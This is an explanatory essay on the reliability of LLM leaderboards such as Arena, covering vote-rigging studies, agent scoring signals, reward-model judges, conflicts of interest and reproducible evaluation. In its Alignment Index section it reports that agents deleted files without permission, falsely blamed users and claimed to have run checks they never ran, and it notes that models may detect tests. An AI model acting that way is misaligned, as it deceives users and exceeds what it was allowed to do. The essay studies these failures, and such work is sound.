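Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that a ranking driven by a few prompts "might not be the end-all-be-all". The article's example is a firm choosing a model to summarize sales reports or sort customer inquiries. The firm should not choose a model just because it ranks first. But if it mistakenly picks the worse of two nearly tied models, it loses very little, because users like the two models' answers about equally often.

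First place matters to the companies that make the models. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* points out that they use these rankings for marketing. A company can advertise first place whether it leads by half a point or by 50, and a reader who sees only the rank can't tell the difference.

### Adding dishonest votes

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated manipulation using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to raise a model's rank, but larger gains took many more. In an idealized version of the simulation, 20,000 dishonest votes raised the chosen models by about ten places. Those models started at around 92nd place on average, so this result doesn't show how hard it would be to reach the top.

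*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with Chatbot Arena's developers, estimates how many dishonest votes would move a model to first place. In its simulation, the second-place model needed 696 and the fifth-place model needed 3,127. Because any one model appears in only a small share of battles, casting those votes would have meant submitting about 45,000 and 206,000 prompts, respectively. The researchers assumed there was no bot protection or similar defense.

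The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026), reports much bigger jumps. It used about 100,000 public votes on 55 models and allowed up to 10,000 manipulated ones. Dishonest voting raised models by up to 20 places, and a combination of other kinds of manipulation raised one model by 45. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to change a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the size of the collection. At that rate, 2,000 votes in their data would correspond to about 185,000 on today's text leaderboard. A new model is probably less protected than that suggests, because it may have only a few thousand votes of its own. On the other hand, their main results on dishonest voting assume that the cheater knows which models wrote the answers. For ethical reasons, they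 didn't try any of this on a live leaderboard, and neither did the other two teams.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone rigging Arena's rankings with dishonest votes. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful cheating would look like ordinary voting. A provider can gain a few points more easily than by rigging votes, and within Arena's rules, by testing many variants in private and publishing the best.

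### Which votes to throw out

Researchers warned Arena about vote manipulation in August and September 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how quickly people could use it, and a system for detecting malicious users. By January 2025, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs.

Min and colleagues tested several defenses and found none that fully worked. A statistical check for unusual voters caught simple forms of cheating, but when the simulated cheater adapted, the check's detection rate fell to 20% and the cheater kept more than 85% of the gain in rank.

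They also tried discarding votes that went against a model's past results. Even when they threw out every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the most effective strategies gained six or seven places. The filter would also discard many honest votes. If A should beat B 75% of the time, a quarter of honest votes go to B, and discarding them all would make A look stronger than it is. The filter would probably also have removed the two GPT-4 losses that Huang and colleagues found. Arena's changelog doesn't mention such a filter.

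Arena introduced a filter for abnormal voters on 17 September 2025, and presents it mainly as a way to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. Such votes can change rankings even if nobody is cheating. In an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal, cited by Huang and colleagues, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. But a filter based on voting patterns may not catch sincere voters who keep missing factual errors, which was the problem Surge AI complained about. Arena doesn't say what share of votes this filter removes, although it gives figures for repeated prompts and for attempts to learn a model's name.

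On 13 January 2026, Arena rebuilt its data pipeline to apply its filters more consistently to all votes. It also extended its limit on votes for repeated prompts to the text-to-image and video leaderboards. The rankings barely changed, so the votes that the filters had missed probably weren't distorting them much. Arena warned that scores based on few votes could move more.

The video leaderboards had another weakness. Arena ran them through the chat service Discord, where several people could vote on the same pair of videos. Arena revealed the models' names after two votes and counted only the votes cast before that. Voting has since moved to Arena's own site, where by March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt could vote.

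Fleisig and colleagues propose verified logins, checks for voters whose choices always help the same model, and limits on submitting many similar models at once. They also suggest giving different groups of prompts equal weight, so that a large number of prompts in one language can't dominate the score.

Their most ambitious proposal gives wins by highly ranked models more weight in the score calculation. In a test of manipulation through extra model entries, this reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

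## Ranking agents by usage signals and model judges

In Arena's battles, a user looks at two answers and says which is better. This works poorly for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as web search and a command line. In one week of 2026, sessions in Arena's Agent Mode averaged 16.5 tool calls, and coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. A user could compare two finished programs by running them, but it is awkward to guide two agents to that point together. If one misreads a file and the other doesn't, the user's next message will fit only one of their sessions.

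The finished work may also not show what the agent did to produce it. Anthropic points out that agents change the environment they work in, so their mistakes can spread and compound. Someone who votes for the nicer of two web pages may never notice that the agent deleted a file while making it.

### One agent per session

Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, has no battles. Arena assigns each new session to a randomly chosen model, doesn't reveal its name, and records how the work goes. The ranking began with five signals, and by 18 November Arena listed four:

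| Signal in June | What Arena measured | By 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | Kept |
| Steerability | How often a correction led to a fix the user accepted | Redefined |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after an error | Redefined as Bash Reliability |
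| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | No longer listed |

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average across all models:

$$\text{net improvement}_m = \bar{y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bar{y}_k$$

Here *ȳ* is a model's average result over its sessions, with recent sessions counting more, and *M* is the number of models. If users confirm success on 70% of a model's tasks and the average model gets 62%, the first model's net improvement is 8 percentage points. Arena then averages the signals. Claude Opus 5 at its High setting scored +12.19% on the August board (Arena, 2026).

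Random assignment is the best feature of this design. If users picked their own models, they would probably give the hardest jobs to the strongest ones, which would make those models' results look worse. Arena can also measure the actual cost of a task, and it found that some models with low list prices are expensive in practice because they take more steps or need more turns to satisfy the user.

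The randomization is imperfect, though, because Arena may switch to another model when a response is likely to fail and break the session. Dropping such sessions would make unreliable models look better than they are, and keeping them would give one model credit or blame for another's work. Arena mentions the switching on its help page but doesn't explain there how it scores these sessions.

### Steerability before and after 30 September

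Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of users and tasks, but the comparison stays fair only if Arena doesn't select sessions by how the model behaved. The original Steerability score broke this condition because it measured only what happened after a user corrected the model. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and one that made none got no credit.

Arena changed the definition on 30 September. The score now covers every turn it can judge, and repeated corrections count more heavily than a single correction that the model resolves at once. Suppose two models each give 100 answers to new requests:

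| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the user corrects | 20 | 4 |
| Corrections followed by an accepted fix | 18 | 3 |
| Old score: accepted fixes per correction | 90% | 75% |
| New score, simplified: accepted answers out of all answers, including fixes | 82% | 95% |

Model A wins under the old definition and B wins under the new one. The simplified score leaves out the extra weight for repeated corrections, but B would still be well ahead if the score included it. Most people would rather work with B, so the change looks like an improvement.

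But the new score no longer measures steerability well. A model C might also need only four corrections and fail at all four. Users would accept 96 of its 104 answers, or 92%, which would put it ahead of A even though A usually makes the corrections users ask for and C never does. Even if each failed correction counted double, C would lead by 89% to 80%. The old score, shown next to the number of corrections, would be more useful to someone who needs an agent that takes correction well.

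### A model judge for the command line

Bash is a command-line program that agents use to run code, search files and install software. Arena's Bash Recovery score had the same flaw as Steerability, because it covered only sessions in which a command had failed. Suppose agents A and B each run 1,000 commands. A fails 50 times and always recovers with its next command, while B fails 5 times and needs three more commands to recover each time. The old score ranks A higher. Bash Reliability, which replaced it on 12 October, measures failures per command and ranks B higher, because B's failure rate is 0.5% and A's is 5%.

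A provider could also game the new measure by training its model to split its work into smaller commands. An agent that does a job in 20 small commands with one failure has a failure rate of 5%, while an agent that does it in five larger commands, also with one failure, has a rate of 20%.

Arena also now uses a language model to detect failures by looking at each command's purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error. Its earlier, simple rules had flagged searches that correctly found nothing and tests that were working properly. They also missed errors in piped commands, where one command feeds its output to the next, because the last command can succeed after an earlier one has failed.

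A model judge is probably more accurate than a fixed rule, since a rule that uses only error codes can't distinguish a bug from an empty search. But anyone with the records could rerun the rule and get the same answer, while a model judge's verdicts depend on the model, its instructions and sometimes chance. In its announcement, Arena calls the new method more accurate but gives no error rate for either method.

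Arena deserves credit for announcing both changes in a public log, explaining what was wrong before, and saying that many models had moved. It also promised to add earlier scores, recalculated under the new definitions, to its public datasets. Outsiders could then see how much of a model's movement came from the new definitions, but they would need the sessions to test the judge or try another definition.

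The help pages are less up to date. The page that Arena updated on 18 November still describes Steerability as the success rate of corrections and, in one place, Bash Reliability as the number of retries after an error.

### What the November refresh rewards

The update of 18 November introduced the Agent Arena Index, which gives the remaining four signals equal weight. Three of the original five signals depended on users' reactions: their clicks, their praise and complaints, and whether they accepted fixes. With tool hallucination removed, these three are now among four, so their combined nominal weight has risen from 60% to 75%. The ranking now depends more on what users think of the work, although Arena introduced it as going beyond preference.

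The refreshed site has separate indices for office work, coding and chat, and reports points instead of percentages. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November covers 69 entries, some of them the same model at different settings. Its leading Anthropic models show how much the choice of signals matters:

| Model, at its Max setting | Coding Index | Task Completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
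| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but only 12 points separate the three models on Task Completion, where Sonnet is first. If the index is an unweighted average of the four signals, Fable must average about 1,537 on the other three. Users may well have good reasons to complain less about Fable's work, but a buyer who mainly wants the job finished could reasonably choose by Task Completion and save $25 a task.

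The Coding Index agrees better with Epoch's test-based index than the text votes do, at least at the top. It ranks Fable first and Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on text, seventh. But the agreement is limited, because the Coding Index ranks GPT-6.2 Astra only sixth, while Astra nearly matches Fable on Epoch's index.

### Votes cast by a reward model

AutoEval, which Arena launched on 30 July, keeps the battles but replaces some of the voters. It uses a reward model, a model trained on millions of past votes to give each answer a number for how much people will like it. To rank a new model, Arena takes real prompts and answers from its live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model then scores both answers, and the difference becomes a fractional vote:

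$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where *r* is the score of each answer. Arena combines these votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. This takes under an hour, and the site labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

Arena tested AutoEval fairly by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026, scoring models released later, and comparing the results with their human votes. The rank correlation was above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. It should therefore put the first- and seventh-place models on November's text board in the right order, but it may not reliably separate first from second.

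AutoEval predicts votes without checking whether the voters were right. If people consistently miss a certain kind of false claim, a reward model trained on their votes learns to miss it too. Ordinary language models used as judges aren't an obvious replacement. Arena's text reward model predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 did, and in September Arena reported that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Two weeks before AutoEval, Arena opened a leaderboard that addresses voters' mistakes more directly by ranking models on factual accuracy as well as preference.

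Arena suggests using AutoEval to pick promising models from a large pool before a full live evaluation. A provider able to do this could screen hundreds of variants instead of 27, and the winner would fit voters' taste even more closely. Training toward that taste can raise a model's rank. In October, Arena reported that the image model FLUX.2-dev rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard after training on 5 million Arena votes combined with explicit quality criteria.

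### Counting agents' misconduct

Arena's Alignment Index checks agents for three kinds of failure, whether or not the user notices them. Arena published it on 8 October, the day it announced a $200 million funding round. An unauthorized action goes beyond the user's request or permissions. False attribution credits the user with something that contradicts the evidence, as when an agent says it removed a test "as you asked" and nobody asked. Deceptive completion is a claim to have finished a task that isn't finished, which Arena had described in June as "bluffing".

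The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena found that even frontier models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had never run.

Votes are especially bad at catching such behavior, because a false report of success is meant to please. Real sessions also have an advantage over fixed benchmarks, which Arena argues stop working once models detect that they are being tested. A user's actual spreadsheet contains few signs of a test.

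*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives an outside estimate of how common these failures are. It used detailed model judges on 8,600 transcripts from internal traffic and a public collection called SWE-chat. Its definition of "overselling success" is broader than Arena's definition of deceptive completion, since it includes overstated certainty and concealed errors. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. The study warns against using its figures to compare models because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, a problem that Arena's random assignment largely solves.

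Models are still hard to rank on rare failures. Arena's 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. A failure that occurs in 1.8% of sessions would appear around 60 times per model, and the measured rate would have a margin of error of about ±0.45 percentage points. Two models' rates would have to differ by more than 0.6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The judge's errors could distort the results more than chance does. A model almost certainly counts the failures, because 90,000 long sessions are too many to read by hand. Suppose 1.8% of sessions contain a real failure, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the clean sessions. It will flag 3.6% of all sessions, and more than half of those flags will be wrong.

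Such errors do limited harm to a ranking if they affect every model equally, but they can reverse it if they don't. Suppose model A fails in 1% of sessions and model B in 2%, and the judge catches 90% of each model's failures. If A's way of reporting its work leads the judge to flag 2% of A's clean sessions but only 1% of B's, it flags 2.9% of A's sessions overall and 2.8% of B's, although B fails twice as often. Some flags also depend on what the judge counts as a failure. If a user asks an agent to fix one bug and it fixes two, one judge could call that helpful and another unauthorized. An outside team could measure both problems by independently marking a sample of the sessions, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

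### A safety ranking without users

On 3 December Arena moved further from its original rankings by publishing one of how often agents carry out dangerous requests. It selected 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). Each of 15 open-weight models received each request five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and other models judged whether the model had helped.

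On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Over five attempts, M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If every attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 95%, so M3.1 Flash must refuse many requests almost every time and usually accept others.

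The results also show why it helps to record actions. Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused after it had already used a tool. A user who saw only the final message would have counted these cases as refusals.

This ranking is much like a conventional benchmark, in that every model gets the same fixed set of requests and no live user pushes back after a refusal. Using the same requests makes the comparison cleaner than one between different sessions, but Arena loses much of the protection against models that recognize a test. Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to run the same test on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

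## Who pays for the rankings

Arena chooses the requests in its safety ranking and the models that judge the answers, and this fall it redefined two of the signals behind its agent scores. It also sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. 20VC's *Arena CEO* (2026), an August episode of the venture-capital podcast with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, included "Can you be the referee when the players are paying you?" among its topics.

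The conflict-of-interest argument has three premises: companies on the leaderboard pay Arena, which runs it; Arena makes decisions that can affect scores; and outsiders can't fully check how it makes them. If all three are true, Arena has a reason to favor its customers, ways to do it, and a decent chance that nobody would notice.

Arena's conflict of interest doesn't mean that it has favored anyone. Evidence of bias would have to come from the scores or from how Arena treats its customers. There doesn't seem to be any public evidence that a payment has changed a score.

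### A hundred million dollars a year

According to Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile from Contrary Research, the arena ran for its first two years on volunteers, academic money and sponsors, including the venture-capital firms a16z and Lightspeed. When the team turned LMArena into a company in 2025, it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations.

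LMArena began selling evaluations to model labs, other businesses and developers in September 2025, under the name AI Evaluations. A customer gets a detailed evaluation based on feedback from Arena's visitors, a sample of that feedback to check the results against, and a committed delivery date. TBPN Digest (2026) compares the product to a "full body scan" of a model, with separate results for math, coding, following instructions and longer conversations.

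Some customers also want data. In January 2026 LMArena listed "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data" among the things in high demand since the launch. Felicis, one of its investors, calls Arena a "benchmark and data source". The labs are therefore buying help improving their models as well as evaluations of them.

The business's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period over a full year, was about $30 million in January 2026. Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that it had passed $100 million by June. Constantin (2026) adds in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use and the income isn't recurring. A large customer could presumably cut its spending without having to cancel a long contract.

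Reuters reported in January that LMArena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, triple its value about eight months earlier. In October Arena raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures, Dell Technologies Capital, a16z and Felicis. Khosla has also invested in OpenAI, and Lightspeed in Anthropic, both of which Arena ranks. Both investors would gain if those companies did well on the leaderboard, although investors don't normally have a say over individual scores.

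Arena also pays the labs for the answers its visitors read. In Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), an interview recorded in December 2025, Angelopoulos said that the labs give Arena the same standard discounts as any other business customer.

It isn't clear how much of the revenue comes from labs rather than other businesses. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as primary customers but gives no amounts. The split matters because a business choosing a chatbot, such as a bank, wants an accurate ranking, while a lab wants accurate results in private but the highest possible public rank.

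### What Arena decides, and what outsiders can see

Arena decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard and how many unreleased variants a provider can test. Allowing extra tests is probably the most valuable way it could favor a provider without changing or discarding votes. In the earlier example, where the variants' true scores have a spread of 15 points, the best of 27 scores about 19 points higher than the best of three, which is most of the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026.

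Arena has limited capacity for these tests, and it has to deliver results to paying customers by set dates. When AI Evaluations launched, Arena was collecting a little over 2 million votes a month, or about 67,000 a day, across all its leaderboards. Suppose a customer wants 3,000 votes on each of ten variants within three days. Arena's rules don't allow battles between two unreleased models, so each vote covers only one variant, and the test takes 10,000 votes a day, or 15% of the total. A university group that wants to test a model that week has to share the remaining votes with everyone else.

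LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Even if it kept that promise fully, paying customers would still have an advantage. A lab could learn from a paid report that voters dislike its model's answers to legal questions, fix them, and move up the rankings without anyone adjusting a score. Everyone gains if the fix makes the answers better, but if it only makes them more pleasant to read, the lab has paid for a higher rank.

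The public can check only part of this. In January 2026 LMArena counted 50 million votes since the previous May and about 145,000 battles released as open data, equal to roughly 0.3% of the number of votes. Asked about Meta's tests before the launch of Llama 4, Angelopoulos said Arena "can't disclose all of the details". A lab would reasonably expect such confidentiality, but it prevents outsiders from comparing Meta's treatment with anyone else's.

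The best evidence on unequal treatment comes from Singh and colleagues, whose data ended in April 2025, five months before the paid service, AI Evaluations, opened. They found that large labs were already testing more variants and appearing in more battles. These findings make the second premise more credible, but they can't show that customers bought those advantages. They also make later evidence harder to interpret, because if big customers get more battles today, the reason may be an advantage that large labs had before the service existed.

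A better test would follow the same provider before and after it became a customer, and compare how many variants it tested, how long it waited and how often its models appeared. Outsiders would need to know when each provider started paying, which Arena doesn't seem to publish. The current rankings are only weak evidence that Arena doesn't simply sell places. No OpenAI model was in the text board's top ten in late November, for example, but nobody outside Arena and OpenAI knows how much OpenAI spends.

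Arena also has its own product to promote. In February 2026 it released Max, a router that sends each prompt to whichever model it predicts will answer best. Arena said in October that the newest version "achieves frontier performance in Agent Arena" and costs 37% less than top models. Arena was judging its own product by its own ranking, a conflict of interest that would remain even if no lab paid it.

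### Why providers chase a rank they may not believe in

Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the score of a different version, the clearest example of a provider using a rank to launch a model. Other providers have used the arena to build interest before a launch. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the code name "summit", and Google tested its image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as "Nano Banana". Google's code name caught on with the public.

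In the Latent Space interview, Angelopoulos and the host credited Nano Banana with changing Google's market share and moving billions of dollars. The model was very good, so it's hard to say how much of its success came from the arena. It also brought Arena many new users, which gives Arena a reason, apart from any fees, to keep testing the big labs' unreleased models.

Zhang says that labs use the site for competitive positioning, among other things, and that the site gives smaller open-source developers a chance to gain visibility. The evidence on fundraising is weaker. Singh and colleagues write that benchmarks heavily influence funding decisions, which is plausible, but they don't trace any specific investment to a model's rank.

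A lab can think that the votes measure the wrong thing and still have good reason to tune its model for them, as long as it believes customers read the ranking. In an invented example, two labs are tied, and the one that pulls ahead would take $10 million in sales from the other. Tuning a model to please voters costs $2 million. If the rival doesn't tune, a lab gains $8 million by tuning. If the rival does, the lab avoids losing $10 million by spending $2 million. Both labs therefore tune, and they end up tied again with $2 million less each.

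Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising a score is expensive, but that the methods for doing it are much clearer than those for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Arena's own researchers are adding to these methods. In November 2026 Arena reported that a model gained 50 Arena points after training with a reward based on agents trying out the applications it built. The higher score may well reflect better software in this case, because an application that breaks when an agent clicks on it would probably also break for a person.

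### Would favoritism ruin the business?

Arena's main reply is that selling rankings would be foolish because its business depends on trust. When the company was founded, LMArena wrote that neutrality and trust would always be "essential to the success of our business". TBPN Digest similarly argues that selling the top rank, even for nine figures, would destroy the platform's value. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that providers can't pay to get on the public leaderboard or to come off it, and that he thinks of the leaderboard as a charity and a loss leader.

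Arena's free leaderboard makes labs care about Arena's opinion, and Arena then sells them a more detailed version of it. This differs from a loss leader, which a shop sells below cost to bring in customers for its other goods. Arena does have some reason to keep the leaderboard trustworthy, because one that nobody trusted would be useless as advertising.

The reply is convincing for an outright sale of first place. Suppose a lab offers $100 million, and exposure would wipe out Arena's entire $3.1 billion valuation. Arena's owners would come out ahead only if the chance of exposure were below about 3%. People at both companies would know about the deal, and rival labs would study the surprising result closely, so a sensible owner would refuse.

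Reputation protects Arena's users less well against smaller favors, which are harder to detect. Suppose Arena gives a customer a few extra test slots to keep $5 million of its business, and exposure would cost Arena a tenth of its value. The favor is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 1.6%. Even a small chance of being caught would therefore make it unprofitable, but outsiders can't see how many slots anyone gets, and the rules don't set a maximum. It would also be hard to prove that the customer got the slots because it was paying.

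Arena could come to favor paying labs without anyone there deciding to. An employee might answer a large customer's request first because that customer writes every day and has a contract with a deadline. After a year of such decisions, the paying labs could have tested far more model variants than the others.

Competitors provide some protection. Cohere's experience suggests that a rival can notice when a leaderboard treats companies very differently, though perhaps only slowly and in part. Its researchers needed months and never saw the private scores.

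Angelopoulos has also talked about evaluation in a way that sounds more like publicity. When the host of Latent Space asked how a company such as Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, could work with Arena, Angelopoulos suggested putting Devin on the arena and showing people that it is "the best or one of the best in the world" at what it does. The remark was casual and is poor evidence of how Arena would score Devin, which could have come last in a real test. But a company that sells evaluations has to find customers, and customers would prefer to hear that they will win.

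### Critics with something to sell

Arena's critics have commercial interests too. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Surge AI sells an alternative to anonymous votes. Scale AI, which also sells labeled data, opened its own voting leaderboard in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Three months earlier, Meta had bought 49% of Scale for $14.8 billion. Owning almost half of a company that ranks models gives a model provider a more direct conflict of interest than buying evaluations from one.

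Arena's admirers are not disinterested either. Midha (2025), an a16z investor who had helped to start the company, argues in *Investing in LMArena* that no business will rely on AI systems "evaluated by their own creators". The argument is a good one, because the alternative to an outside evaluator with customers is often a lab grading its own model.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Cohere's researchers had a conflict of interest in two of their best-known claims. Their count of Meta's private models has held up, but they dropped the 100-point gain from later summaries. Arena's replies need checking too. In the Latent Space interview, Angelopoulos still objected that the paper put open models' share of the data at only about 9%, but that figure covered only fully open-source models.

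### Code, grants and audits

Arena has made its calculations much easier to check. In December 2025 it released Arena-Rank, the code that turns votes into scores, and in April 2026 it published the entire history of its leaderboards. Anyone with the code and a set of votes can check the arithmetic for mistakes, and researchers can search the history for sudden changes that the changelog doesn't explain. Neither release shows how many variants each customer tested or which votes Arena threw out before it ran the code.

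Arena also pays for outside research. Its program *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* offers up to $50,000 per project and gives some projects access to Arena's data under agreements that limit its use. The researchers work independently by default, and Arena encourages them to publish. Only tenure-track faculty at US institutions can apply, so Cohere's researchers couldn't have used the program to study private testing.

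Arena announced the first seven grants in September 2026. One went to Steven Wu and Andrew Ilyas at Carnegie Mellon University, who are studying whether cheap training on people's preferences can game Arena. Arena deserves credit for funding a project that could embarrass it. Still, it is paying these researchers and deciding what data they can see, which is a milder form of the problem it has with its customers. The seven grants would cost at most $350,000, about 0.35% of Arena's annual revenue at June's rate.

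An outside audit could examine the decisions that the code and the grants don't cover. The auditor would need Arena's full records of private tests, sampling rates and discarded votes, and a list of paying customers with the dates they signed up. The auditor would also need the right to publish its findings without Arena's approval. Arena doesn't seem to have commissioned such an audit. In the meantime, it could add a column to the leaderboard showing which providers are customers.

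## Open, deterministic evaluation

Arena needs an outside auditor because the public can't recompute most of its scores. Some evaluators avoid this problem through open evaluation, which means publishing their questions, prompts, code and the models' outputs so that anyone can rerun the test. Many also use deterministic scoring, a fixed rule that always gives the same output the same mark.

A test can be open or deterministic without being both. MT-bench's questions are public, but two of its judges may disagree about an answer. A bank could write a secret multiple-choice exam and mark it by a fixed rule, but nobody outside the bank could check the results. Arena is partly open and partly deterministic. Anyone who runs its code on the same votes gets the same scores, but the votes are opinions, and Arena publishes only some of them.

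A fixed scoring rule makes only the marking deterministic. The model may still answer the same prompt differently each time. If B is correct and the model answers B on Monday and C on Tuesday, the rule correctly gives it 1 point and then 0. To guarantee the same score on both days, the evaluator also needs deterministic generation, which is much harder to achieve.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024; revised May 2026) explains why evaluators accept rigid rules. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, and the best programs for telling whether two phrasings mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. An evaluator can restrict the answers until a simple program can check them, trust a model judge anyway, or ask people, as Arena does.

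### One question, from template to average

Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reproduces an MMLU question about GDP per person in the United States in 1850, at 2011 prices. The four options range from about $300 to about $15,000, and the correct answer is B, about $3,000.

The evaluator starts with a template, a fixed text with gaps for the question and the options. For its Tülu 3 model, the Allen Institute for AI used a template that requires brief reasoning and then a set closing sentence with the chosen letter in parentheses. The evaluator also fixes the decoding settings, such as the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable next token.

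If the model writes a few lines about the American economy and ends with the required sentence and "(B)", a search pattern finds the letter and a program compares it with the answer key. Under this method, called exact match, the question earns 1 point if the two match. For a programming question, the evaluator uses unit tests, which run the model's code on prepared inputs and check the results. The score is the average over all the questions.

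If the model ends with "so it was roughly $3,000", it has chosen the right option, but the search pattern finds no letter and the answer scores 0. A deterministic rule makes this mistake every time. Meta's Llama 3.1 models lost marks in a similar way on a set of hard mathematics problems, according to the guidebook of Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face. The models found correct answers but wrote them in the format of a different mathematics test. An outsider who can read the outputs can tell a wrong answer from a badly formatted one.

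Even averaging the scores requires a choice. MMLU covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. The official script weights every question equally. Biderman and colleagues point out that weighting every subject equally instead changes the result by several points. Researchers often don't report which method they used.

### Scoring by log-likelihood

Evaluators can also score multiple-choice questions without having the model write anything. They feed it the question followed by each possible answer and record how probable the model makes that answer. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice the program adds their logarithms:

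$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the question and *y* is an answer of *m* tokens. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice.

Longer answers are at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Suppose the question is which gas plants take in, and the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.28. It gives "carbon" 0.30 and then "dioxide" 0.90, so "carbon dioxide" gets 0.27 and "oxygen" scores higher. Dividing each total log-probability by the number of tokens gives about −0.65 for "carbon dioxide" and −1.27 for "oxygen", so the right answer scores higher. Two evaluators could therefore mark the model differently from the same probabilities.

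The prompt matters even more. Biderman and colleagues scored five models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two ways. In one, the prompt left out the options and the program compared the probabilities of the answer texts. In the other, the prompt listed the options and the program compared only the letters:

| Model | Answer texts, options not shown | Letters, options shown |
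|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |

Guessing gets about 25%, so the two weakest models seem to have learned almost nothing when they have to answer with a letter. But on an easier set, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% on answer texts and 26.5% on letters, so it had evidently learned a fair amount of science and failed at the format. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes rankings as well as scores. Their table supports the claim about scores much better than the one about rankings, since only the bottom two models change places, and by less than the margin of error. However, Mistral's lead over Llama-2 grows from 7 points to 30.

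Log-likelihood scoring is less useful for today's commercial models, because many companies don't give outsiders the probabilities. It can also overstate the ability of a model that would have given an answer outside the listed options if it had written freely.

### What 80% on 500 questions means

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right. If the questions are a random sample of the kind the evaluator cares about, the standard error of the score is

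$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. This uncertainty remains even if the rule marks every answer perfectly, because another 500 questions would have been a little easier or harder for this model. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 80% on it has a standard error of 3.1 points.

Someone who reruns the published test and also gets 80% has confirmed that the evaluator reported the result correctly. They would need new questions to confirm that the model can answer about 80% of such questions.

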